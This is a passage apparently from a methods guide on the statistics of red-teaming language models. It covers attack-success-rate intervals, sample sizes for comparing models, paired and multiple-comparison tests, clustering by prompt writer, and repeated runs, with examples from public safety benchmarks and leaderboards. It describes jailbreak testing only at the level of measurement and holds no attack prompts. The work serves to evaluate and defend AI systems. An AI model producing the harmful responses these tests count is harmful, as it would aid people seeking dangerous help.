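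Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which needs no more data. For *k* successes in *n* prompts, with *z* = 1.96, it runs between

[ *k* + *z*²/2 ± *z* √( *k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4 ) ] / ( *n* + *z*² )

For three successes in 300 prompts, the simple formula gives an interval from −0.1% to 2.1%, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. In the example with a true ASR of 1%, Wilson intervals contain the true rate about 97% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the results. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", is safe but usually wider than necessary.

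### A score of zero

When no prompt succeeds, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the true success rate is certain to be zero. A better approach is to find the highest true rate that would still give no successes 5% of the time. If each prompt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* prompts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After no successes in 300 prompts, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%.

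Kaur applies this to AdvBench, an existing set of 520 prompts, where no failures gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about one in 174. A model that fails once in every 1,000 prompts would still pass all 520 about 59% of the time. To bring that chance below 5%, a tester needs roughly 3,000 prompts.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result, meaning zero failures, should change someone's mind. Suppose a buyer thinks a model is equally likely to fail on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts makes the lower rate about 14 times as likely as the higher one, which is strong evidence. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result makes the lower rate only 1.3 times as likely. Kaur argues that when failures are rare enough, testers should stop asking for bigger sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

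### Comparing two models

A comparison needs more prompts than a single score because both scores are uncertain. If the two models' results are independent, the variances add, and the standard error of the gap is

√( [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / *n* )

A test at 5% significance declares a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Two equally safe models would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap would fall short half of the time, so the test would have a statistical power of only 50%. For 80% power, the usual target, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Writing δ for the true gap, the condition is δ = 2.80 × SE. Solving for *n* gives

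*n* = 7.85 × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80, before rounding. For ASRs of 10% and 15%, this is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 683 prompts. For 1% and 2%, it is about 2,300. The variance is much smaller at low rates, but the gap is smaller too, and squaring the gap matters more.

Kaur calculates that telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes 4,670 prompts, and estimates that the power to detect that difference is 22.6% with AdvBench and 18.7% with HarmBench's 400 text prompts. The power estimates appear to use a one-sided test, which looks for a change in only one direction and is easier to pass. Strong models often have failure rates in this range, so a developer who halved a model's failures would usually see no significant improvement on either set.

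Low power also distorts statistically significant results. With 100 prompts and true ASRs of 10% and 15%, the standard error of the gap is 4.7 points. Power is about 19%, and the measured gap must exceed nine points to be significant. Every significant result in the right direction therefore exaggerates the true five-point gap by more than 80%. A reader who sees only published significant results will greatly overestimate the difference between the models.

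### What pairing saves

A fixed set gives both models the same prompts, so their results are usually related, and only the discordant prompts affect the gap.

To use this in the calculation, give each prompt a value of 1 if it succeeds only against Model B, −1 if it succeeds only against Model A, and 0 otherwise. The average value is the gap, δ. Squaring the values turns every discordant prompt into 1, so the average square is the discordant share, *d*. The variance of one prompt's value is therefore *d* − δ², and the number of prompts needed is

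*n* = 7.85 × ( *d* − δ² ) / δ²

Suppose the ASRs are 10% and 15%, with 2% of prompts succeeding only against the safer model and 7% only against the weaker one. Then *d* is 9% and the tester needs about 275 prompts instead of 683. If the results were independent, 22% of prompts would be discordant and the tester would need 683 again. The tester needs fewer prompts only because the models agree more often than chance would predict.

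McNemar's test applies the same idea to finished results. If *b* prompts succeed only against one model and *c* only against the other, the test statistic is

*z* = ( *b* − *c* ) / √( *b* + *c* )

In the opening example, models A and B scored 36 and 50 out of 360. Without the results for each prompt, the gap is 1.6 standard errors, which isn't significant. Now suppose that 27 prompts succeeded against both models, leaving nine that worked only on A and 23 that worked only on B. McNemar's statistic is then 14 / √32, or 2.47, which is significant. The interval for the gap, which was −0.8 to 8.6 points without the results for each prompt, narrows to 0.8 to 6.9 points.

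When there are few discordant prompts, an exact version of the test is safer. It calculates the probability that tosses of a fair coin, one for each discordant prompt, would split at least as unevenly as the observed result. For nine against 23, that probability is 2%. With five discordant prompts, even a five-to-zero split gives 6%, so a comparison with fewer than six discordant prompts cannot reach significance at the 5% level. The earlier five-prompt comparison of two library chatbots had three, so its result could not be significant.

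The coin-toss version also partly answers the objection about random sampling. It tests whether the split is more lopsided than it would be if the two models were interchangeable on each prompt, which makes sense for any fixed list. Applying the result to other prompts still requires an argument that they are similar to those on the list.

### How much agreement to expect

The planner has to estimate the discordant share before running the test. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when two models have similar scores, the variance of the paired difference is usually about *p*(1 − *p*), half of what it would be for independent results. At an ASR of 10%, about 9% of prompts would be discordant.

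Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics and coding. Models learn those skills from similar material, so they tend to get the same questions wrong. Different companies' models may be less alike in what they refuse, because each company decides which harms to train against and which attacks to patch. They may therefore agree less than Wang's rule suggests, while two versions of one company's model probably agree more.

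The discordant share can matter more than the size of the gap. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of video question-answering models, reports a 3.0-point gain that was more informative than one of 3.5 points on the same number of questions. The change that produced the 3.0-point gain altered few answers, so discordance was low.

Miller's planning formula works in the same way and also covers repeated responses to each question. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. That figure uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference, but the correct variance is 1/12, which gives 727 questions. Neither figure transfers directly to jailbreaks, where each result is 0 or 1 and most are 0. Telling 10% from 13% would take about 1,770 prompts if the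 results were independent, and about 880 with half as many discordant prompts. Miller's advice that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable for gaps of about three points, but 1,000 is far too few to tell 1% from 2% and more than enough to tell 10% from 20%.

### Sample sizes for common comparisons

The table below shows the formulas' results for a range of rates, at 5% significance and 80% power. The last column assumes half as many discordant prompts as we would expect under independence, in line with Wang's rule.

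| ASRs of the two models | Gap (points) | Prompts needed if results are independent | Prompts needed with half the discordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 1% | 0.5 | 4,670 | 2,330 |
| 1% and 2% | 1 | 2,320 | 1,150 |
| 2% and 4% | 2 | 1,140 | 565 |
| 5% and 7% | 2 | 2,210 | 1,100 |
| 5% and 10% | 5 | 432 | 212 |
| 10% and 12% | 2 | 3,840 | 1,920 |
| 10% and 15% | 5 | 683 | 338 |
| 10% and 20% | 10 | 196 | 94 |
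| 20% and 25% | 5 | 1,090 | 542 |
| 40% and 45% | 5 | 1,530 | 761 |
| 40% and 50% | 10 | 385 | 188 |

Detecting a two-point gap takes anywhere from 565 to 3,840 prompts, depending on the rates and the overlap. A planner therefore needs a rough idea of the scores before choosing a number of prompts, which usually means running a small pilot. The pilot can't estimate the discordant share precisely, since five discordant prompts out of 50 are compatible with a share anywhere from 4% to 21%. It is safer to plan with the column for independent results than to count on pairing to reduce the number of prompts. Even the numbers in that column are too low if the two models tend to fail on different prompts, which could happen if the writers refined some attacks against one model and some against the other.

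The smallest gap worth detecting depends on how the comparison will be used. A buyer who would switch suppliers only for a ten-point improvement doesn't need a prompt set that can detect a two-point difference. A developer whose model already withstands 99% of attacks may care a great deal about a difference of half a point.

The table assumes independent prompts and a perfect judge. Several variations on one idea count as fewer independent prompts. If the judge catches 90% of true successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures, true ASRs of 10% and 15% are measured as 10.8% and 15.2%, and detecting this smaller gap takes about 913 independent prompts instead of 683.

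### How small the public sets are

Most public sets are too small to detect many of these differences. Beyer and colleagues found that commonly used safety sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often test on part of a set, sometimes as few as 40 prompts. If 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from 41.7% to 58.3%. Beyer and colleagues add that the uncertainty about real attacks is probably much greater, because attackers' prompts won't all come from the same simple distribution as the set.

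Beyer and colleagues illustrate the problem with OpenAI's claim that its o1 model was better than existing models at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They estimated the counts for two public sets by measuring pixels in a chart OpenAI had published. Of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, o1 answered 232 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 222. A gap that size would arise by chance about 12% of the time between equally good models. Of StrongREJECT's 313 harmful prompts, o1 refused 274 and Claude refused 247. That difference is statistically significant using the automated judge's verdicts but not using human ones. The public sets alone therefore didn't support the claim, but Beyer and colleagues accept it because OpenAI also had results from larger internal sets.

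Their test treats the two models' results as independent, even though both models answered the same prompts. o1 wrongly refused 18 of the harmless prompts, and Claude wrongly refused 28. If both models refused at least 13 of the same prompts, the difference would be significant in an exact paired test. The chart doesn't show this overlap, so nobody outside OpenAI can check. An unpaired test would need about 816 harmless prompts to detect a true gap of this size with 80% power, more than three times as many as XSTest has.

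Small prompt sets have some advantages, as Beyer and colleagues acknowledge. They make it practical to run automated attacks that need a lot of compute, and they can still detect large effects. Fifty prompts are enough to distinguish an attack success rate of 10% from one of 32%. A set that size can show that a new attack works at all, but it is too small to rank five strong models.

### The Scale AI leaderboard

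Scale AI's retired ranking, which counted the responses that reviewers judged seriously harmful, shows how little a set of 1,000 prompts can reveal about strong models. The Wilson intervals below are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Violations per 1,000 prompts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 4.1 to 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 5.4 to 18.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 13 | 7.6 to 22.1 |
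| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14 | 8.4 to 23.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 9.9 to 25.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20 | 13.0 to 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 37 | 27.0 to 50.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 53.1 to 84.2 |

Scale AI printed the top score as "8.00±8.00", a range that includes a true rate of zero even though reviewers had confirmed eight violations. The published margins match the distance from each score to the upper end of its Wilson interval, so the company apparently calculated a lopsided interval and printed the longer side as the margin in both directions.

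An unpaired test can't separate the top five models. The largest gap among them, 8 violations versus 16, is 1.64 standard errors. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about 2,900 independent prompts, and separating first place from second would take about 35,000. The five may still differ in safety. The interval for the gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs from 1.5 fewer violations per 1,000 prompts for Claude to 17.5 more, so Claude could have two or three times as many violations as Gemini in the wider population of prompts.

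Gemini 1.5 Pro had 8 violations and GPT-4 Turbo had 20. The gap is 2.29 standard errors, which is significant if this is the only comparison, even though the two models' intervals overlap. Readers often take overlap to mean that there is no significant difference, but that rule is too strict.

The paired result depends on how many prompts succeeded against both models. If none did, all 28 successes came from discordant prompts, and McNemar's statistic is 12 / √28, or 2.27. If all eight prompts that worked on Gemini also worked on GPT-4 Turbo, only 12 prompts are discordant, and the statistic is 12 / √12, or 3.46. The exact test's p-value falls from 3.6% in the first case to 0.05% in the second. For Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the overlap could change the conclusion, because the exact test would find a significant difference if at least six of the eight prompts that worked on Gemini had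 also worked on Claude.

Scale AI's public table doesn't show the overlap between models. An eight-by-eight grid showing the number of successes shared by each pair of models would have been enough for every paired test, and the company could have published it without releasing any prompts.

### Testing many pairs

Eight models make 28 pairs. If all eight were equally safe and a reader tested every pair at the 5% level, an average of about 1.4 pairs would appear to differ, and at least one would do so about half of the time. People will talk about the pair with the largest gap, which is also the one most likely to have been produced by chance.

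The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 28 pairs, a p-value must be below 0.05 / 28, or 0.18%, which means the difference must exceed 3.12 standard errors instead of 1.96. Holm's version gives the same protection and detects at least as many real differences. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 / 28, the next with 0.05 / 27 and so on, and stops at the first that isn't small enough.

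Without a correction, unpaired tests find 14 significant differences among the 28 pairs of models on Scale AI's leaderboard. Holm's method leaves 11: GPT-4o is worse than each of the other seven models, and Mistral Large is worse than the top four. The difference between Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo is no longer significant. With an exact paired test and the Bonferroni correction, it would remain significant only if all eight prompts that worked on Gemini had also worked on GPT-4 Turbo. A reader can therefore sort the models into six strong ones and two weaker ones, but has little basis for ranking the strong ones.

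Correcting for multiple comparisons takes more prompts when a leaderboard is long. With 28 pairs of models, the Bonferroni correction roughly doubles the number of prompts needed for 80% power, so telling 10% from 15% takes about 1,370 independent prompts. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models that stand in for survey respondents, compares 37 models, or 666 pairs. With 100 paired observations, the correction raises the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.48. Detecting a difference of 0.28 with the correction would take nearly three times as many observations.

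A tester can avoid many of these extra prompts by choosing the comparisons in advance. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is safer than the last one needs only one test, however many other models appear in the table. Comparing one new model with seven rivals takes seven tests, rather than the 28 needed to compare all eight models with each other. The tester has to choose before seeing the results, because picking the pair with the largest gap and testing only that pair amounts to testing every pair.

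### Scores for each category

A prompt set large enough to compare overall scores is usually too small to compare scores by category. The plan described earlier had 360 prompts in six harm categories, or 60 in each. If six of the 60 prompts in a category succeed, the ASR is 10% and the Wilson interval runs from 4.7% to 20.1%. With independent results, the full set can distinguish an ASR of 10% from one of 17%, but a single category can distinguish 10% only from about 30%.

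*SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within their authority, reports this limit. Each of its cells has 45 scenarios and uses an exact paired test. The smallest gap a cell can detect with 80% power is about 18 points if ten scenarios are discordant and about 42 points if all 45 are, so the cells can reveal dramatic failures but not modest improvements.

Some categories are even smaller. The public *FORTRESS* set has nine prompts on illegal weapons. If a model refused all nine, its true failure rate could still be as high as 28%, even if the prompts were independent.

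Small categories can also show large differences by chance. If a model's true ASR is 10% in all six categories, with 60 prompts in each, the highest category score will typically be about 15% and the lowest about 5%. A reader might wrongly conclude that the model is especially vulnerable to fraud prompts. If the tester compares two equally safe models separately in each category, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of the six tests will show a significant difference. The corrections for testing many pairs of models apply here too, and a leaderboard that reports every category for every pair needs to correct for the number of both categories and pairs.

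Bowyer and colleagues recommend treating each sub-task separately. They argue that testers shouldn't use the size of a whole test to justify statistics for its parts, because results from different sub-tasks don't come from the same distribution. That is right for category scores, but the overall score can still have a valid interval if the plan fixes the number of prompts in each category and the score is defined as an average over those categories. The tester calculates the variance within each category and combines the variances according to the categories' weights. The resulting interval is usually slightly narrower than the one from the simple formula. With 180 prompts at an ASR of 2% and 180 at 18%, the standard error of the average is 1.52 percentage points instead of 1.58.

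For a margin of ±3 points at an ASR of 10%, each category needs about 384 prompts, so six categories need about 2,300. AILuminate's 12,000 private prompts would provide about 1,000 for each of its 12 categories if divided evenly, which gives a margin of ±1.9 points at the same ASR. A tester with a smaller budget can choose the one or two categories where precision matters most and give them several hundred prompts each. The tester can still count the other categories toward the overall score, and either report their individual scores with wide intervals or leave them out.

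## Related prompts and repeated runs

The sample-size calculations so far assume that results on different prompts are independent. In a real set, many prompts share a writer, a base request or an attack technique. If a model has learned to recognize the courtroom scenes one writer uses to disguise requests, it will resist most of that writer's prompts, and a twentieth courtroom scene will add little information to the first nineteen.

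### The design effect

Suppose a set has *n* prompts in groups of *m*, and each result has variance σ². Any two results from the same group have a correlation of *r*, while results from different groups are unrelated. The variance of the total number of successes is the sum of the *n* separate variances plus a contribution from every related pair. Each prompt has *m* − 1 partners in its group, and each partner adds *r*σ². Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the ASR:

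Var(ASR) = (σ² / *n*) × [ 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated prompts that would give the same precision.

If ten writers contribute 100 prompts each and *r* is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 1,000 prompts give about as much precision as 168 independent ones. At an ASR of 10%, the margin of error grows from ±1.9 points to ±4.5. A correlation of 0.05 at this ASR means that the writers' own success rates have a standard deviation of 6.7 points. Some writers would succeed with 3% of their prompts and others with 17%, for example, which is an unsurprising amount of variation.

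| Writers | Prompts each | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 10.95 | 91 |
| 10 | 100 | 5.95 | 168 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.95 | 513 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.20 | 833 |

Asking the same ten writers for more prompts barely helps. However many they write, the effective sample size can't exceed 200, the number of writers divided by *r*.

Measured correlations vary widely between tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a school mathematics test that generates many problems from each template by changing its details. Problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates it contained the true score only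 51% of the time. On a programming test, tasks from the same software project had a correlation of only about 0.04. The correlation between red-teamers' related prompts could fall anywhere in this range, so a tester has to estimate *r* for the set being used.

### Which groups count

Differences between writers add uncertainty only if the claim extends to other writers. If the claim covers only prompts that these ten people would write, the same ten would take part in any repetition, so they can be treated like harm categories with fixed quotas. If the claim is about red-teamers of this kind, the tester might have hired ten others, so the design effect applies.

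The same reasoning applies to techniques. MLCommons can report how models fare against its 11 attacks without treating the attacks as a sample, but a claim about jailbreaks in general would rest on only 11 examples. Base requests are nearly always a sample from a larger population. If results on the 11 versions of each MLCommons request had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 4, and the 2,904 prompts would provide as much information as 726 independent ones.

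In an intermediate case, Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from eight of the ten projects that had enough tasks. The score varied slightly less than with 40 tasks drawn at random. Every draw included most of the available projects, so the choice of projects added little variation.

Qiu also shows a misleading correlation of 0.40 in another mathematics test, between problems that shared a subject and difficulty but had no common source. Fixing the mix of subjects and difficulties stopped the correlation from misleading. A red-team planner should likewise fix the quotas first, then calculate *r* for whatever could still vary.

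When nobody has recorded which prompts are related, software can infer the groups. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning, and finds dependence in widely used tests. It uses the number of groups as the effective sample size, which is an underestimate if prompts within a group still behave differently. Grouping by similarity also won't reveal that the same person wrote a prompt about a bank robbery and another about a poisoning, so it is better to record each prompt's writer, base request and technique from the start.

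### Why ten groups are few

A tester who estimates *r* from a set by ten writers has only ten writers' averages to compare. Suppose the estimated design effect is 5.95. If the averages follow a bell curve, the true design effect could be anywhere from about 2.8 to 20, and the effective sample size from 50 to 355.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which doesn't require a separate estimate of *r*. The tester subtracts the overall ASR from each result, adds up these deviations within each group, and squares each group's total:

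SE = √( sum of the squared group totals ) / *n*

If a group's results all lean in the same direction, their total is large, which makes the standard error large. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions per passage.

This approach also becomes unreliable with few groups. In Qiu's mathematics test, a related method that resamples whole templates produced 95% intervals that contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. The intervals for 40 programming tasks from a single project never contained the true score, because differences between projects can't be estimated from one project.

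The remedy is to estimate *r* from other data. Qiu recommends using a pilot with several prompts from each of at least 15 sources, or earlier systems' results on the same test. On the programming test, results from three earlier systems were enough to predict how much a typical new system's score would vary. When Qiu widened the ordinary intervals using pilot correlations, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. A fixed set makes it easy to use earlier results, since every model already tested on it supplies an estimate of *r*. The correlation differs between models, so the tester should check it again against the new results.

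### Groups in a paired comparison

When two models are tested on the same prompts, the design effect has to use the correlation of the paired differences. Suppose one writer succeeds with 30% of prompts against both models, and another with 5% against both. Each model's results depend heavily on the writer, but the gap between the models is zero for both writers, so grouping by writer adds no uncertainty to the comparison. If the first writer's techniques work on only one of the models, the differences cluster by writer, and the result of the comparison depends on how many such writers the tester hired.

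*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, illustrates the distinction. It collected 2,400 responses by giving 120 prompts to four models five times each. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 responses were worth about 407 independent ones. According to the study, applying this correction to differences between models would go in the wrong direction, because those comparisons are more precise when every model receives the same prompts.

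*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, is a more extreme case. It has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results on questions from the same rule have a correlation of roughly 0.90. Its thousands of questions therefore provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones, and the margin around a score of 75% grows from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. *DiagnosticIQ* concludes that three leading models within a point of one another can't be separated. That may be right, but the wide margins don't establish it, because a rule that is hard for all three models widens each model's margin without affecting the gaps between their scores.

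*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the differences to compare nine pairs of neighbouring models on a general knowledge test with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. The median correlation was only 0.001, but because the groups were so large, the median design effect was still 1.88. For two of the pairs it was 6.7 and 31.5, because most of the gap between the models came from particular subjects. Fourteen groups are too few to estimate these figures precisely, but a tester should still check for the same pattern in a jailbreak comparison, where one attack technique could easily produce most of the gap.

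The number of prompts a comparison needs is the number from the paired formula multiplied by the design effect of the differences. Telling 10% from 15% took 338 unrelated prompts when the models had half the discordance expected under independence. If ten writers supply the prompts and the differences on prompts by the same writer have a correlation of 0.02, it takes about 1,020. If the correlation is 0.03, no number of prompts from ten writers is enough, because the effective sample size can't exceed 10 / 0.03, or about 333.

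### What 52,272 ratings amount to

Appen's bilingual study has 52,272 ratings but only 363 scenarios. Each scenario has two versions, both written in two languages. Four models responded to each version in each language, and nine raters per language rated every response, which makes 144 ratings per scenario.

Ford and colleagues analysed the ratings with a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that estimates the effects of interest together with the variation between groups. For attack success, it works roughly as follows:

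1. Convert the probability of success, *p*, to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Effects can then add up without pushing a probability below 0 or above 1.
2. Start from a baseline and add an amount for each factor under study, such as the AI model and the language. These are the fixed effects.
3. Add an amount for the particular scenario and another for the particular rater. These are the random effects. The statistical model treats them as draws from two bell curves centred on zero and estimates how wide each curve is.
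4. Estimate everything together. If a scenario or rater has few ratings, the method pulls its estimate towards the average, so that a few odd ratings don't count for too much.

The standard deviation of the scenario effects was 1.74 on the log-odds scale. If a typical scenario succeeds 10% of the time, a scenario one standard deviation more effective succeeds 39% of the time, and a scenario one standard deviation less effective succeeds 1.9% of the time. Ford and colleagues note that the choice of scenario accounted for more of the variation than the choice of AI model.

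At the study's overall ASR of 25%, this spread implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 between ratings of the same scenario. The design effect is then 1 + 143 × 0.3, or about 44, so the 52,272 ratings give an estimate of the overall ASR about as precise as 1,200 unrelated ratings would. Adding raters could raise that figure only to 363 / 0.3, or 1,210.

Comparisons between the AI models are less affected, because all four faced the same scenarios. But the analysis gives each scenario a single effect across all AI models, so it does not account for a scenario that works especially well against one of them. It therefore treats nine ratings of one response as nearly independent evidence about the difference between models. Ford and colleagues report that the odds of success were 1.43 times as high against GPT-5 as against Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an interval from 1.32 to 1.56, which is probably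 too narrow. Adding a random effect for each combination of scenario and AI model would help, as would adding one for each of the 26 writers, whom the analysis leaves out.

### What repeated runs add

A tester can average out the randomness in a model's responses by running each prompt several times.

Let *pᵢ* be the probability that prompt *i* succeeds on a single run. These probabilities differ from prompt to prompt, and their variance is the between-prompt variance, *B*. Each run of prompt *i* also has a variance of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), and the average of this over all prompts is the within-prompt variance, *W*. Averaging *k* independent runs of a prompt divides *W* by *k* but leaves *B* unchanged, because rerunning a prompt doesn't make it more typical. Averaging over *n* unrelated prompts then divides both parts by *n*:

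Var(mean) = [ *B* + *W* / *k* ] / *n*

Suppose *B* is 0.10 and *W* is 0.06. Their sum, 0.16, is the variance of a single result at an ASR of 20%. Unlimited runs of each prompt would reduce this variance to 0.10, which helps only as much as having 1.6 times as many prompts. The table shows this for a set of 500 prompts.

| Runs per prompt | Responses per model | Standard error (points) | Prompts run once that would be as precise |
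|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.79 | 500 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.61 | 615 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 1.50 | 714 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 1.46 | 755 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.41 | 800 |

Treating 5,000 responses to 500 prompts as 5,000 independent results would give a standard error of 0.57 points instead of 1.46.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero just to reduce noise between runs. At that setting, a model nearly always chooses its most likely next word. Suppose a model's chances of answering various true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This removes the within-prompt variance but triples the between-prompt variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs cannot reduce between-prompt variance. Users who run the model at a higher temperature will also see different behaviour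 from what the tester measured.

Asking the same judge again adds even less information than rerunning the model, because a judge that misunderstands a response usually does so every time. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and instructions, the ten ratings provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

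### How often the result changes between runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen 2026; released December 2025, revised October 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 876 base requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which have 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 responses in total. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across their 20 responses.

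For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen checked how often the majority label from a few runs matched the majority label from all of them.

| Runs | All temperatures | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

The first column uses the majority of 20 runs, and each of the others uses the majority of five runs at that column's temperature. The small samples are part of the larger ones, which raises the agreement somewhat. Larsen recommends at least three runs in general. The revised version adds that one run is enough at temperature 0, that high temperatures need more than three, and that ten are better when the runs span several temperatures.

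These percentages describe how well a few runs classify a single request. They don't mean that an ASR from one run is wrong by 7.5 points. If 100 requests each succeed in 40% of runs, running each once will give the correct ASR of about 40%, even though about 40 results disagree with the majority. Scoring each request by its majority label over many runs would give an ASR of zero. Testers who repeat runs should average them, unless their attempt rule calls for something else.

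Some of the changes came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels for nine of those requests. Copyright requests were far less stable than the rest. Larsen used plain requests and small models, so results for red-teamers' prompts to leading models could vary more or less.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety test based on regulations and company policies. Each model answered each prompt three times at temperature 0, as in an ordinary test, and then 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Every model failed at least once on more prompts in the longer test. At temperature 0, Gemma's responses were harmful 5.4%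 of the time and GPT-OSS's 1.3%, a ratio of about four to one. Counting other failures to refuse raised the ratio to 11 to one, and then counting gibberish too lowered it to 2.5 to one.

Broadwater found that the estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 runs per prompt, but a stable estimate can still be specific to those 90 prompts. If all of Gemma's harmful responses came from prompts that failed every time, its 5.4% rate would represent about five prompts. The Wilson interval for five failures out of 90 is 2.4% to 12.4%, and rerunning the same prompts would not narrow it.

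A second paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), describes the same method and four models, with about 225 prompts. It reports identical figures from a preliminary test, so it isn't independent confirmation. In three runs at temperature 0, 14.4% of responses failed, but 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. If every pair had been equally likely to fail, only about 63% would have had none. The failures were therefore concentrated in certain prompts and one especially weak model.

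Broadwater concludes that testing with few runs systematically underestimates risk. This is true of the share of prompts that fail at least once, which can only rise with more runs, but the expected value of the average failure rate is the same after one run as after 100.

### When repeats are the better purchase

Only repeated runs help when the claim is about the exact prompts in the set, such as whether 12 patched jailbreaks still work. By the rule of three, a jailbreak that fails in all 30 runs could still work up to about 10% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs of each jailbreak, all without a success.

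Repeated runs also help catch rare failures, which a single run will usually miss. Whether they improve the estimate of the average failure rate depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. Suppose 300 prompts, run ten times each, produce no failures. Concluding that the true rate is probably below 0.1% assumes that every prompt has about the same small chance of causing a failure, so that the runs are effectively 3,000 trials. If a few prompts in the population always cause a failure and the rest never do, the nine repeats of each prompt add no information, and the rate could still be 1%.

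Kaur gives an example of a published result that counts bad prompts but not bad responses. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 stated that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal in four cases out of 328 prompts. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many were worse. If it counted a prompt whenever at least one response was worse, between 0.24% and 1.2% of responses were worse. Kaur asks testers to report the number of prompts, the number of runs and the correlation between runs, which would remove this uncertainty.

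Repeats also help more in a paired comparison than for a single score. Pairing cancels out the difficulty that a prompt has for both models, which reduces the between-prompt variance but leaves the randomness in each model's responses. Wang likewise finds that pairing can reduce the noise from the choice of questions, but that the noise from random answers needs separate treatment. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5, or from 12.9 to 6.8 with the variance corrected as in the last section. The example assumes success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, so repeats would help less for a strong model that refuses nearly everything.

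### Dividing the budget

The right number of runs depends on what a new prompt costs. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when the number of runs per prompt is about

*k* = √( (*W* / *B*) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of one more run) )

The cost of a run includes the responses and judgements for every model in the comparison. For a comparison of two models, *W* and *B* should be the variances of the paired differences.

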